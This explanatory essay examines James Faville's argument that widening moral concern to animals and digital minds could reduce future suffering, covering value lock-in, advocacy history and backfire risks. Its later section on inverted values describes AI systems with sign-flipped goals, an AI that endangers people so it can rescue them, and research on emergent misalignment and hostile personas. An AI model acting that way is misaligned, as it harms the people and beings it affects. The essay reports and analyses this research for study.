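# James Faville's case for moral circle expansion as a way to reduce s-risks

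## Who James Faville is and why they think moral concern shapes future suffering

James Faville is an independent researcher who works on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a far greater scale than any that has existed so far. In posts and comments on the web forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), they have argued that one way to lower such risks is to widen the range of beings that people care about. The hope is that whoever holds power in the far future will then be less likely to neglect or mistreat animals, digital minds and other beings unlike themselves. Advocates call this work moral circle expansion. Faville supports it but thinks it can backfire, and would rather people used the phrase less.

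Faville came to the subject largely through animal welfare. Their internships, listed on their forum profile, were at Wild Animal Initiative, Animal Charity Evaluators and the Center for Reducing Suffering, a group that researches s-risks. They were a summer research fellow and later a community associate at the Center on Long-Term Risk, another s-risk organisation, and took part in SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Their stated interests include AI alignment, artificial sentience and "animal advocacy from a longtermist perspective". Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority.

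### The terms

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A civilisation could avoid extinction and still face an s-risk, for example if it settled other planets and continued factory farming there.

A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. The philosopher Jeff Sebo used his dog as an example in an interview with the Prindle Institute (2025). What happens to the dog matters to the dog, so Sebo has responsibilities to the dog, not only responsibilities to other humans concerning the dog.

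The moral circle is the set of beings to which a person or society gives moral consideration. The image goes back to the nineteenth-century historian W. E. H. Lecky, who wrote that benevolence first extends only to the family, then to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity and finally the animal world. Peter Singer took it up in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). On this definition, fish can be moral patients and still lie outside nearly everyone's moral circle. Some writers use the phrase differently, as in Sebo's 2025 definition, "the set of beings who matter for their own sakes", which Morville quotes in *The Moral Circle*. In that sense, if fish are moral patients, they are already in the circle, even if nobody gives them moral consideration. Faville uses the first sense, in which persuasion can expand the circle.

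Value lock-in is a point after which the values that govern the future become very hard to change. Faville worries most about a singleton AI, a system that no rival can overrule, but they also mention a political singleton and advanced brainwashing.

### What Faville has written

Faville's published record is short. It starts with *Is skilled hunting unethical?*, a LessWrong post published no later than June 2019, when they added a note calling their own framing "terrible". Faville gave five arguments that hunting is wrong even if the hunter is skilled enough to give wild animals an easier death than nature would. The one they found most persuasive was that hunting makes killing and eating animals look normal to other people. Refusing meat signals that compassion for animals matters, and Faville thought this signal was important for preventing massive suffering, both now and in the future.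 They also endorsed trying to make meat as stigmatised as cigarettes, calling this "a very good strategy for expanding humanity's moral circle".

A commenter asked how anyone would control wild populations without hunting. Faville's only answer was to found a science of wild animal welfare and spread opposition to speciesism (discounting a being's interests because of its species), so that people would carry out large interventions once they had the means. Faville's later argument applies the same reasoning on a larger scale, holding that if people's values change now, a more capable future society will act on those values.

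In an EA Forum comment from 2020 or later, Faville listed takeaways from two reports they had drafted during internships, one on longtermist animal advocacy and the other on helping artificial sentience (artificial systems, including emulated brains, that can have experiences). They apologised for giving the conclusions "without the supporting argumentation" and said they ought to finish the reports soon.

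The main source is *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”*, an EA Forum post that grew out of a lightning talk. Faville wrote most of it in 2022 but prioritized other projects and published it in 2023 or later. The title of an earlier draft, *The hidden complexities of “moral circles” + a theory of change for longtermist MCE*, describes the contents better, because the longest argument is about how advocacy today could affect beings in the far future. Faville ended the published version by announcing a sequel, "The AMS model of advocacy", and elsewhere in it promised an alternative to moral circle expansion and a fuller discussion of backfire.

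In August 2025, Faville's profile listed two posts, this one and an announcement of a course at the Center on Long-Term Risk. It did not list the two draft reports or the sequel. Some of the largest claims in the case therefore appear only as single lines in a comment, and readers have to look elsewhere for arguments to support them.

### Why the moral circle might matter for s-risks

Faville wrote in that comment that astronomically many animals could suffer tremendously far into the future, on farms, in the wild and in simulations. Others have also argued from the number of animals. *Longtermism and animals*, a chapter whose key points appear on the EA Forum, estimates that up to 10¹⁵ aquatic vertebrates are alive today, more than 100,000 per human. At that ratio, the total welfare of fish could outweigh that of humans even if each fish counts for very little. The chapter adds that many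 animals on factory farms, and possibly many in the wild, have lives that contain more bad than good. *Should Longtermists Mostly Think About Animals?* adopts total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, and finds no way to avoid the conclusion that animals dominate that sum.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney was more sceptical in 2020. He held that the effects of typical longtermist projects on animals are very unclear, even whether they are good or bad, and that counting animals would probably change the quantitative results by no more than one or two orders of magnitude. *Longtermism and animals* rejects both points.

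Faville's claim is about the far future, so counts of animals alive now can't establish it, and each of the three settings requires a separate assumption. Farms matter only if people keep farming animals despite the substitutes, and in *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* Faville considers a future in which new foods replace meat entirely and farmed animals survive only in a few sanctuaries. Wild animals would probably have to spread beyond Earth to reach numbers far above anything in the past. Simulated animals suffer only if computers can have experiences. Replying to someone who argued that consciousness requires analog hardware, Faville pointed out that people who want to create artificial sentience would then use analog computers. That is a fair answer where someone sets out to make a conscious mind. It is a weaker answer for simulations, where the suffering would usually be a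 by-product, because someone who simulates an ecosystem to get data has no reason to pay extra for hardware that can feel pain.

Faville called for a "near-universal and robust" expansion of moral concern to animals, on the ground that small groups of speciesist holdouts could cause astronomical suffering over long enough periods. They gave no argument for this claim, but an example with invented figures shows how one might go. If almost everyone stopped farming animals but a few holdouts continued at a thousandth of today's volume, then after a thousand years the holdouts would have farmed as many animals as the world now farms in one year. After a million years, they would have farmed a thousand years' worth. That would be terrible but hardly astronomical, so a long duration is not enough. The holdouts would also have to grow, for instance by settling new planets and farming there.

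The holdouts would also need to be left alone, since a majority that cared about animals might ban the practice. Faville describes futures in which a ban would be hard to impose, including a highly libertarian one where everyone has a capable AI assistant and nobody may interfere with anybody else, and one where humanity scatters through space before it has built up much shared knowledge. Faville also makes a point that counts against the argument in *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”*: if cultured meat becomes cheap and impossible to tell from real meat, few people will have an interest that conflicts with the animals'. Even then, Faville adds, some people might prefer food that came from a once-sentient being, and a handful of them would be enough for the holdout argument to work, provided they can expand.

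If the argument is right, the danger depends on the least concerned group that has room to grow, so a society's average level of concern is a poor guide to it. Along these lines, Faville concluded that animal advocates might prioritize keeping their ability to reach every segment of humanity.

The remaining part of the case is about timing. Faville thought that expanding the circle to animals could become easier or harder in future, and that harder was more likely, "mostly because strong forms of value lock-in seem very plausible to me". The later post says "quite plausible". Faville doesn't argue for the probability in either text. The closest published work is Tobias Baumann's *Longtermism and animal advocacy* (2020), an essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering that Faville recommends. Baumann urges advocates to put lasting social change ahead of immediate relief, and to aim at "locking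 in persistent moral consideration" of nonhuman beings. His advice is about what to do if values can become permanent, and isn't evidence that they will.

Faville also gives a reason to expect the opposite trend. If no lock-in occurs, they tend to think that people's moral views will come to reflect the real interests of other beings more closely, as long as people are motivated to understand those interests. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on lock-in. Without it, delay harms the animals who suffer in the meantime but may not make the far future much worse. If lock-in does occur, and advocacy now can influence which values get fixed, a late start could be irreparable and an early success could last. Faville discusses whether advocacy can have that influence at much greater length.

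### Fish, dogs and what gets locked in

Which values get locked in also matters. A commenter on *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* remarked that some people credit campaigns for fish, but not campaigns for dogs, with expanding the moral circle. Faville replied by imagining that people kept their present values but gained far more power to act on them. Dogs should then do fairly well, because people in many communities already accept that a dog's interests are very important, and where dogs suffer it is mostly because too few people know about the problem or do anything about it. Fish would gain nothing, because most people see them as closer to living objects and wouldn't want to use the extra power to help them.

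If lock-in fixes the list of species that count morally, any species not on the list by then will stay off it. In that case, advocates should extend concern to as many species as they can before lock-in. A campaign for fish does this far more than a campaign for dogs.

If lock-in instead fixes a more abstract value, such as care for all sentient life, later generations could work out that fish qualify, provided that judgements about sentience do not depend too heavily on values. Advocates would then need to spread the general principle. Campaigns for fish would be useful mainly because they reinforce it, and Faville allows that campaigns for dogs might do so too. The work may not be urgent if there is not even a "soft" lock-in, which would make spreading concern for neglected species much harder but not impossible.

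Faville did not say which of these they expect. A campaign that argues for protecting fish because they can suffer would seem useful under either assumption. If a campaign improves conditions on fish farms without changing how people see fish, it might not help in either case. Faville makes part of this point, noting that some fish welfare campaigns may produce little new moral concern. Much also depends on what psychologists call the secondary transfer effect, in which concern for one group raises concern for another. Faville's impression is that its significance for nonhumans is debatable.

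### The trouble with the circle

Faville also lists doubt about transfer among four objections to the metaphor of an expanding circle. The metaphor implies that each gain makes the next more likely, but more concern for one group may do little for any other. Of the four objections, this one weakens Faville's own case most, because it gives less reason to hope that advocacy for animals will carry over to digital minds.

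Another objection is that moral concern sometimes shrinks. Faville cites *The Narrowing Circle*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, and singles out the example of ancestors, whom people in many regions now care about less than people once did. According to guzey's summary on Reddit, Gwern's main charge is that the story of an expanding circle leaves out every case in which modern ethics narrowed the set of beings that count, such as by excluding the gods and sacred places of the ancient world. *The moral circle is not a circle* (2019) makes a good case that factory farming was not a contraction of this kind, at least in the West, because farmed animals were already well outside the circle when it began. As in the fish thought experiment, the harm grew enormously while attitudes stayed roughly the same.

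Faville also asks which axis the moral circle is supposed to expand along, since no single measure of distance ranks a foreigner, a pig and a person not yet born. Faville points to Michael Aird's *Moral circles* (Convergence Analysis, 2020), which adds that a person can have some concern for two beings without having the same amount for each. Ruiz has since developed this distinction in *Beyond the Expanding Circle* (2026), separating a circle's width (who counts at all) from its depth (how much they count). He represents Singer's view as a cylinder, because comparable interests weigh the same whoever has them, and the common view as a cone, because weight falls with distance. Both views can therefore include exactly the same beings but treat them very differently.

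The last objection is that expansion is not inevitable, since historical accident may permanently exclude deserving groups. Like the point about shrinking concern, this objection helps Faville's case, because if the circle widened by itself, advocacy could only speed it up.

In *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* Faville concludes that these flaws may justify retiring the term, and says they would prefer to talk about the "finer-grained consequences" of work for animals or artificial sentience. They still use the term in the post, partly because other people will. The commenter who had raised fish and dogs agreed with the proposal and had offered an example of a more specific claim, which a study could show to be false, unlike a claim about the moral circle. The example was that advocacy for fish, rather than for dogs, might have longer-term effects on how people treat other animals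 like shrimp.

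## How present attitudes could reach future beings

In *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”*, Faville describes two imaginary people. John does not think that animals' interests matter, but he is vegan and urges others to be vegan too, because he believes that accepting cruelty to animals encourages cruelty to humans. Mary thinks that animals' interests do matter, but she keeps eating animal products because giving them up seems like too much effort, or because she puts other good causes first. John does more to help animals alive today, but Faville tentatively argues that animals in the far future have more to gain from people thinking as Mary does.

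Faville argues that present attitudes shape those of future decision-makers, whose attitudes shape their actions, which in turn affect the wellbeing of future moral patients. Faville uses "decision-makers" to mean the actors, human or AI, whose choices will determine how moral patients fare. They could be ordinary people if the future is democratic or leaves matters such as diet to individuals. Otherwise, they could be elites or AI agents. Faville is "not very confident in any of these points", and present attitudes would lose their influence if any step failed.

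### From present attitudes to future ones

One reason to focus on attitudes comes from a proposal to have a very powerful AI pursue people's extrapolated volition, meaning what they would want if they knew more and had longer to think, rather than their current wishes. Faville expects such an AI to rely more on second-order preferences (how people would like to behave) than on the preferences their habits reveal. It would probably give more weight to Mary's considered view that animals count than to her shopping, which suggests that she wants cheap meat. John's views give the AI a reason to protect animals only as long as cruelty to them makes people crueller to each other, which might stop being true if machines ran the farms.

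Faville adds that some forms of lock-in that don't involve AI would probably also preserve what people believe more than what they do.

The reasons on the other side are psychological. People sometimes resolve cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against their beliefs, by changing the belief to fit the act. Most of the people whom advocates persuade might therefore drift back to views that suit their habits. People also like to do what they and their ancestors have always done. And campaigns to change behaviour are more likely to alter people's surroundings in lasting ways, which could shape later attitudes more than persuasion does. But changes in behaviour can be short-lived too. Many vegetarians, for example, go back to eating meat.

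Faville favors focusing on attitudes, but both reasons for this assume lock-in. In any human society, dissonance, habit and tradition can lead people's attitudes to follow their behavior. If the future unfolds gradually, a century without farmed animals might well lead a country's people to believe that animals matter, and John's example would have contributed as much to that change as Mary's convictions.

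Extrapolation could also erase the influence of present attitudes. If reflection corrected every moral error, John and Mary would end up with the same values. For their present attitudes to make a difference, the outcome of reflection must depend on where people start. Baumann's 2017 essay *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* gives some reason to think it does: the values people endorse after reflection often depend on which values they met first, or on which ones people they respect hold.

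### From future attitudes to future lives

Faville treats behaviour as the product of attitudes, knowledge and the constraints of the environment. Science will probably keep advancing unless civilisation collapses, so future decision-makers are likely to know more about which beings can suffer and how to help them, and to have more freedom to shape the world as they like. Once ignorance and scarcity matter less, their behaviour will depend mostly on what they care about. Mary, for example, would have little reason not to help animals if doing so took no effort and took nothing from her other causes.

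Faville raises the possibility that a small amount of concern might be enough in a sufficiently rich future. Baumann offers a present-day parallel. Stunning animals before slaughter and basic welfare laws prevent much of the suffering that factory farms would otherwise cause, although society has fairly little concern for those animals. Baumann thinks a minority that cares about all sentient beings could secure many such easy improvements. This is more hopeful than Faville's warning that a few speciesist holdouts could cause astronomical suffering, but the two claims are compatible, because a minority can win reforms within a legal system and still have no power over a group that has left it.

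Greater knowledge may not reach everyone, for instance if humanity scatters through space too early or splits into tribes that disagree even about facts. Faville thinks that stable totalitarian states are the most plausible setting in which ignorance would do great harm to moral patients. Some mistakes may also rest on values, such as a belief that wild animals are always best off without human interference, and more science might not correct them. Constraints could also persist, such as the Darwinian competition Baumann mentions, in which the best competitors would shape the future regardless of what anyone else valued.

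The last link, from behaviour to wellbeing, requires decision-makers who can reliably affect moral patients' wellbeing on a broad scale. Where no such decision-makers exist, some actions taken now could still have lasting effects. Faville's examples are gene drives, which spread a chosen genetic change through a wild population, and measures to stop life from Earth reaching other planets. However, an unaligned AI would probably reverse these actions or make them irrelevant. Existential risk is another exception, since present actions may determine whether any future decision-makers or moral patients exist.

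### Whether advocacy can change values for good

Expanding the moral circle now would be of little use to future beings if nobody could change values in a lasting way. Faville does not find this worry very persuasive, because the antislavery movement changed attitudes or behaviour broadly and permanently, and because lock-in could preserve a change that would otherwise fade.

*Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) is the fullest study of the precedent from an animal advocate's point of view. When campaigners founded the Abolition Committee in 1787, hardly anyone discussed ending slavery. Public opinion moved quickly. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade with about 390,000 signatures, more than the number of people who could vote. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it voted to end slavery in most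 of the empire.

Many of the signatories resembled Mary. In Manchester, most petitioners' wages depended on the trade, because the town wove cotton picked by enslaved people and sold cloth to slave ships, yet a large share of the adults signed. Campaigns to change what people bought had mixed results. A boycott of West Indian sugar involved perhaps 4–6% of the British population at its peak and cut sales by a third to a half, but it declined when a slave revolt in the French colony of St. Domingue pushed up the price of sugar. American campaigners spent about two decades urging people to avoid all slave-made goods, then largely gave up in favour of politics. Anthis and Anthis conclude that advocates should put political campaigns ahead of consumer change. That fits Faville's preference for changing attitudes, as long as people express them in politics.

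However, the attitude that spread was narrow. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, once chaired a dinner at which the African and Asian guests ate behind a screen. After emancipation, former slaves worked under harsh laws, planters brought in indentured labourers from India, and Britain kept buying slave-grown goods from other countries. This history is good evidence that a society can permanently outlaw a practice, but weaker evidence that advocates can make people care about the victims as equals. A locked-in future would need some of that wider concern, because new practices could harm the same beings in ways that no existing law covers.

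Persuasion was also only one cause of British abolition. In 1806 abolitionists got a partial ban through Parliament by presenting it as a war measure. By 1832 senior officials were warning that Britain could lose its colonies to slave revolts, and the final settlement paid slave owners a sum equal to about 40% of the national budget. The historian Christopher Brown, interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, argues that the American Revolution and its aftermath created the political and moral conditions in which a British movement could form. If he is right, equally able campaigners a few decades earlier might have achieved little. Farmed animals also can't organise revolts as enslaved people did, or write a bestseller as the former slave Olaudah Equiano did in 1789.

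One success can't show how often such movements succeed, either. Sentience Institute's *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology* explains that the institute picks cases for their similarity to the movements it wants to help, which is sensible for learning about tactics but doesn't give a success rate. After five case studies, the institute's *Key Lessons From Social Movement History* recommends looking for chances to bypass public opinion. Where that works, the attitudes of a few officials matter more than those of the public.

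Baumann argues more generally that the case for moral advocacy rests on three assumptions, namely that it increases the number of people with the values in question, that better values lead to better actions, and that human values will have some influence over the future. As a possible counterexample to the second, he says that many animal rights advocates support preserving wilderness, which he implies could be bad for wild animals.

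He also considers the objection that values behave like an ecosystem and return to an equilibrium, perhaps because every campaign provokes a counter-campaign. He replies that democracy, feminism and anti-racism changed societies on a large scale, partly through advocacy, and that few people would fight against compassion, since nobody wants to minimise welfare. The history of slavery is evidence against this last claim. The planters' lobby didn't need to want suffering to oppose abolition. It was protecting profits, and it outspent the abolitionists and helped to delay abolition for decades. Paul Christiano argued that spreading values is often zero-sum because rival groups cancel each other out. Baumann similarly replies that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites.

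Another objection is that technology drives values. On this view, industry made slavery obsolete and the campaigners merely came along at the right time. Baumann thinks values and technology influence each other, as when concern for animals speeds up the development of cultured meat. His best reply is that advocacy now produces people who can act in the coming decades, for instance by shaping advanced AI, and that their work could last even if society's values later reverted. He ended up "mildly optimistic" about moral advocacy and fairly agnostic about whether it is better than working on technology directly.

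### A head start in a random walk

In a footnote to *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”*, Faville also argues that an early increase in society's concern for some group can have a lasting effect without lock-in, even if values change unpredictably. Suppose that this concern follows a random walk, rising or falling by a random amount at each step. If the walk starts at k instead of 0 and takes the same random steps, it is always higher by k, so its total over t steps is higher by t × k. If k is 0.1 and t is 1,000, the gain is 100.

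The result depends on the initial shift never fading. Two variations, which are not in Faville's footnote, illustrate this. In the first, only 90% of the remaining shift survives each step. The total gain is then 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …), or about 1 instead of 100. This is a numerical version of Baumann's equilibrium objection. The second variation adds lock-in, which would help only if it came early. If values froze after ten steps, about a third of the shift would survive permanently and the total gain would be about 35. If they froze after fifty steps, almost none of the shift would remain, and the total gain would be about 1.5.

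If nothing fades but values invert at the outset with probability p, turning concern into hostility of the same size, the expected gain is (1 − p) × tk − p × tk, or (1 − 2p) × tk. A 10% chance of inversion lowers the expected gain from 100 to 80. At 50% it is zero, and above that the push does harm on average. Faville accepts that inversions could make greater concern "quite bad".

The footnote therefore addresses the worry that values are unpredictable, but not the worry that they return to a set level. We need historical evidence to tell which of these describes real moral change, and antislavery is only one case.

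### The people who build AI

If AI systems become the decision-makers, the attitudes of the people who design them might matter more than anyone else's. Faville first considers the case where alignment fails and an AI with unintended values takes over. Its developers' design choices could still affect how much suffering it causes, even though its values would not come directly from them.

One example is a proposed method for building AI systems that people can safely interrupt, which compensates an interrupted AI with the reward it would have received had it kept running. To work out that reward, the system might simulate what would have happened, and a detailed enough simulation could contain beings that suffer. Faville doesn't consider this a large concern in itself, but uses it to show that two safety methods could differ in how much suffering they risk. In another example, some ways of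 making decisions or bargaining could make catastrophic conflict between AI systems more likely, and Faville thinks developers who care about nonhumans may be more alert to such worst cases. Even so, competition between companies and the facts about what works probably determine the most basic design choices, whatever developers care about.

If alignment succeeds, developers could give an AI values like their own, which might then last indefinitely. Even developers determined not to do this could not avoid some choices. If they questioned an AI before deployment about the future it would bring about, they would have to decide whether to ask about animals and artificial sentience. If everyone received a capable AI assistant, someone would have to decide whether it may harm animals or digital minds when its user tells it to.

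Developers would also have to choose whose preferences the AI extrapolates. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret compares the standard proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, which includes only living humans, with versions that include only men or only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. After ideal reflection, these people might decide to treat everyone else well, but few of those left out would want to rely on it. Animals and digital minds would be in the same position under the standard proposal. Moret argues that leaving them out risks astronomical suffering, for example in simulations or in sentient processes inside the AI itself, and that developers should directly include the interests of all sentient beings if they can and no stronger reason counts against it.

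The usual reply is that humans already care about animals to some extent, and after reflection would care as much as they should. Moret doubts this because people have inflicted immense suffering on animals for taste. But that is evidence about behaviour, and many people who buy factory-farmed meat may be more like Mary than like someone who thinks animals don't matter. An AI that followed people's considered views could treat animals better than their owners do now. How much better would depend on how many people are like Mary, so advocates have a reason to care about attitudes if developers keep to the humans-only version.

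Faville's view of developers' importance is unclear. Faville describes the difference in how much individuals' attitudes matter as "large and (in expectation) predictable", and suggests that surveys report the views of groups such as software engineers separately, but is sceptical in a footnote that developers' moral attitudes will have an outsize influence on the long-term future.

AI developers as a group may be unlikely to determine which values shape the future, even if each developer has far more expected influence than an ordinary person. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 1% chance that the values of 10,000 developers get locked in, and a 99% chance that the values of all eight billion people count equally. Each developer would then have about 8,000 times the expected influence of an ordinary person. Faville uses the doubt about whether developers' values will be locked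 in to conclude that advocates should hardly shift their effort from countries where farmed animals have few defenders to places where AI developers live. On these figures, that conclusion is too quick unless developers are also thousands of times harder to persuade. Faville's other reason, that nobody knows how reliably more animal advocacy would change developers' minds, holds up better.

### What companies write and what testers measure

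Since Faville published the post, AI companies have put more of their intentions in writing. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and state that the text "directly shapes Claude's behavior". The writers include a few named employees and several Claude models, so a small group of people and existing AI systems is already writing values for later systems. This supports the idea that developers matter, but the values are far from locked in. Askell and colleagues expect to revise the document, and they ask Claude to put human oversight ahead of its own ethical judgement for now, so the overseers' attitudes still matter.

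Anthropic also treats Claude as a possible moral patient. Fortune (2026) reported that the company wants neither to overstate nor to dismiss that possibility, and that it writes that if Claude has experiences such as satisfaction or discomfort, they matter. Fortune called this stance unusual for a technology company and contrasted it with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The overview of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which has since been revised, says the company aims to benefit users, developers and "all of humanity" and to prevent serious harm to "users or others". "Others" could cover animals, but the only intended beneficiaries the overview names are human.

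An AI system's written values may differ from its conduct, as Mary's do. The EA Forum's index page *AI x Animals* lists tests from 2025 and 2026, including AnimalHarmBench, the moral compassion benchmark MORU, and ANIMA, which evaluates how language models reason about animal welfare. A model could do well on ANIMA and still ignore animals when it has a job to do. Jonah Woodward's July 2026 test addresses that gap by checking whether an AI travel agent considers animal welfare unprompted when a bullfight is on offer. The index gives titles and dates but no scores, so it shows only that researchers have begun to measure the difference. The travel agent test is more relevant to Faville's chain than ANIMA is, because an AI decision-maker would affect animals through what it did unprompted.

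## How raising concern could backfire, and why hostility may matter more than indifference

Advocates could persuade people to care more about animals and still leave animals worse off. Faville uses the term "backfire risk" for this and for other damage such efforts might do to people's ability to improve the future. *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* sorts most of these risks by whether they come from changing what people do or what they think.

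### Provoking opponents

Animal advocacy tends to be more popular on the left than on the right. If concern for animals keeps growing on the left, groups that define themselves by opposing the left may start to treat unconcern for animals as one of their own values. People's actions are easier to see than their thoughts, and more likely to threaten others. Faville "weakly" believes that American Republicans would be more likely to eat extra meat if most Democrats were visibly vegan than if most Democrats only said they cared about animal welfare.

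A movement's reputation can suffer in a similar way. If the public finds concern for insects absurd, effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time) would lose more credibility by spending huge sums on insects than by endorsing the cause in passing. Faville doesn't think the damage is large enough to make existing work on insects counterproductive. In both cases the harm depends on opponents noticing, so a canteen that quietly changes its recipes gives them little to react to.

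Opposition could also come from former vegans. Faville said in a comment that some feel betrayed and want to say so, and that other opponents can use their stories. The research group Faunalytics found that 37% of the former vegetarians it surveyed were interested in trying again, which eased this worry a little. Faville also mentions trolls, who might harm animals because they enjoy breaking other people's moral rules, but is unsure whether changes in attitudes or in behaviour would provoke them more.

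Faville offers no data on polarisation, and behaviour and attitudes are harder to separate here than they seem. A few years of higher meat consumption would have little effect on the far future. The lasting harm would come if unconcern became part of conservative identity and lock-in then preserved it. That is a change in attitudes, which loud statements of belief could also cause.

### Caring about animals but misjudging their interests

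Faville imagines a third person, Susan, alongside John and Mary. Susan thinks that animals' interests matter, but also that existing is always better than not existing. She therefore supports factory farming, because the animals would otherwise never have lived. Philosophers call this argument the logic of the larder. Faville thinks Susan is badly wrong about what is good for animals, but they are still in her moral circle. If advocates led many more people to think like Susan, farms might breed more animals.

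People who come to care about wild animals could make a similar mistake by insisting that nobody ever interfere with them. Faville thinks that current work on wild animal welfare generally avoids encouraging this, but could encourage it by being too conciliatory. Later generations may not correct Susan's error even though they know more, because no discovery about animals' feelings would show that existence can be worse than nonexistence.

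Magnus Vinding develops this worry in *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering*. He quotes the essayist Brian Tomasik, who shares Baumann's concern about people who care about animals and want to preserve wilderness. Tomasik adds that people who care about digital minds might want to create as many happy ones as possible, and accept a risk that others will suffer. Many popular ethical views favour larger populations of the beings that count, provided their lives meet a certain standard, which can be low. Vinding notes that some people think even most lives on factory farms might meet that standard.

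A demanding standard can also permit a great deal of suffering if the future is large. Vinding considers a rule that allows one day of the worst suffering for every ten years of sublime happiness. He applies it to 10³⁰ beings who each live a hundred years, or 10³² years of life. The rule would allow more than 10²⁸ years of the worst suffering. Even if it required 10¹⁵ times as much happiness, it would still allow more than ten trillion years of such suffering.

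A society that cared nothing for these beings might never create them, so Vinding thinks there is a low but significant probability that a narrower moral circle would lead to less suffering for them. But people also create animals they don't care about whenever it is useful, as farming shows. Vinding still considers expanding the circle quite beneficial in expectation, though less beneficial, and much less reliable, than promoting values that give priority to reducing suffering. He would rather advocates did both, since concern for suffering that covered only humans would miss most sentient beings.

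A commenter on a list of open questions from Sentience Institute pointed out that the problem doesn't depend on Vinding's ethics. People who value wild animals' freedom or right to life but give little thought to their experiences might build many faithful simulations of the Amazon rainforest, with all the suffering a rainforest contains.

The list itself raises a different danger, that concern gives blackmailers something to threaten. If every powerful agent cared about digital minds, none would want to carry out a threat to torture them, and such threats might become rarer. But any such threat would also have more force, because its target would give up more to prevent it. If only some agents cared, the indifferent ones could exploit the others. The near-universal concern Faville hopes for would avoid this, but concern might be uneven before it becomes near-universal.

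### AI systems with inverted values

In the most extreme case, an AI ends up with the opposite of the values its developers intended. An error might flip the sign of its goal, so that it minimises what it should maximise. A near miss could also have terrible results. Faville imagines an AI that is told to help humans but learns to count an act as help only if the person was badly off beforehand. If it maximised the number of such acts, it might put people in terrible situations so that it could rescue them.

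Faville also mentions the Waluigi effect, the claim that training a language model to have some trait makes it easier to bring out the opposite trait. If developers trained a chatbot to care about animals, and its hostile counterpart escaped and took over the world, animals might be worse off than under an AI whose developers had never thought about them. Faville makes this conditional on the effect really producing inverted values, "as is sometimes claimed".

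Research since 2025 has shown that language models can acquire hostile personas. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, a result known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with other training data and methods. They compared the models' internal activity before and after training and found a "toxic persona" feature that controlled the effect more strongly than any other. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

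These personas seem to come from ordinary text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models. By strengthening a single feature, they could make well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for the source of those features, they found stories about villains and domination. Training on the stories didn't reliably make models misbehave, but training on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did.

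These experiments support the idea that a model can contain a hostile persona. They don't test Faville's worry, because they start from harmful training material, whereas Faville's chatbot starts from training meant to make it kind. A direct test would be to train one model to care about animals, leave a similar model without that training, bring out a hostile persona in each, and check whether the first is crueller to animals.

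In theory, training a model to be kind could strengthen a cruel persona. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat a model as a combination of personas whose weights add up to one. Each persona makes some outputs more likely and others less. They prove that if developers raise the weight of a benevolent persona while the model's overall behaviour stays almost the same, something else must offset the change.

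A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a kind persona pushes behaviour up by 1 per unit of weight, a cruel one pushes it down by 1, and a neutral one has no effect. If the kind persona gains 0.1 of weight and behaviour must not change, the cruel one must also gain 0.1, and the neutral one loses 0.2. The cruel persona's weight can stay the same if a second kind persona loses 0.1 instead, or if developers let behaviour improve. Developers who train a model to care about animals want its behaviour to change, but they often limit how far it can move from the earlier version. The theorem matters in practice only where that limit is tight. Lee and colleagues call their analysis a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have found these personas in any particular model. They also prove that, within the theory, bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it reduces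 misbehaviour more than strengthening the benevolent one alone.

It is also unclear whether a hostile persona has stable values that an AI would pursue over time. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained a Qwen model on six kinds of harmful material. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and called themselves misaligned, while others behaved harmfully but called themselves aligned. The paper's term for the second group, "inverted-persona" models, refers to their self-description and doesn't imply that their values are the reverse of anyone's. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct and coherent. If so, some of the hostility may come from this damage, and a model damaged in this way seems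 less likely than a consistently hostile one to carry out a long plan against animals.

Developers have ways to suppress these personas. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a Gemma model playing a sadist who enjoys others' pain. When researchers pushed the model's internal activity towards its usual assistant persona, it replied that it was an AI and couldn't actually do harm. But some remedies may only hide the problem. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found that diluting the harmful data, or training on harmless data afterwards, could leave a model that passed general tests but still misbehaved on prompts resembling the original training.

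The Center on Long-Term Risk, where Faville has worked, now studies this risk directly. Its paper *A Case for Model Persona Research* argues that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both x-risk and s-risk. The centre's *Model Persona Research Agenda* gives particular attention to spite, sadism and punitiveness, but acknowledges that no specific path to catastrophe seems especially likely.

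### Weighing the upside against the risk

Faville concludes that attitudes are the target with the greater upside and the greater risk of backfire, but *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* does not give a verdict on which target is better overall. Faville says advocates should strongly prefer strategies that hold up against the known backfire risks. They have some sympathy with the view that people should avoid trying to influence the far future at all, since it is often easier to make things worse than better, but they are not convinced enough to give up.

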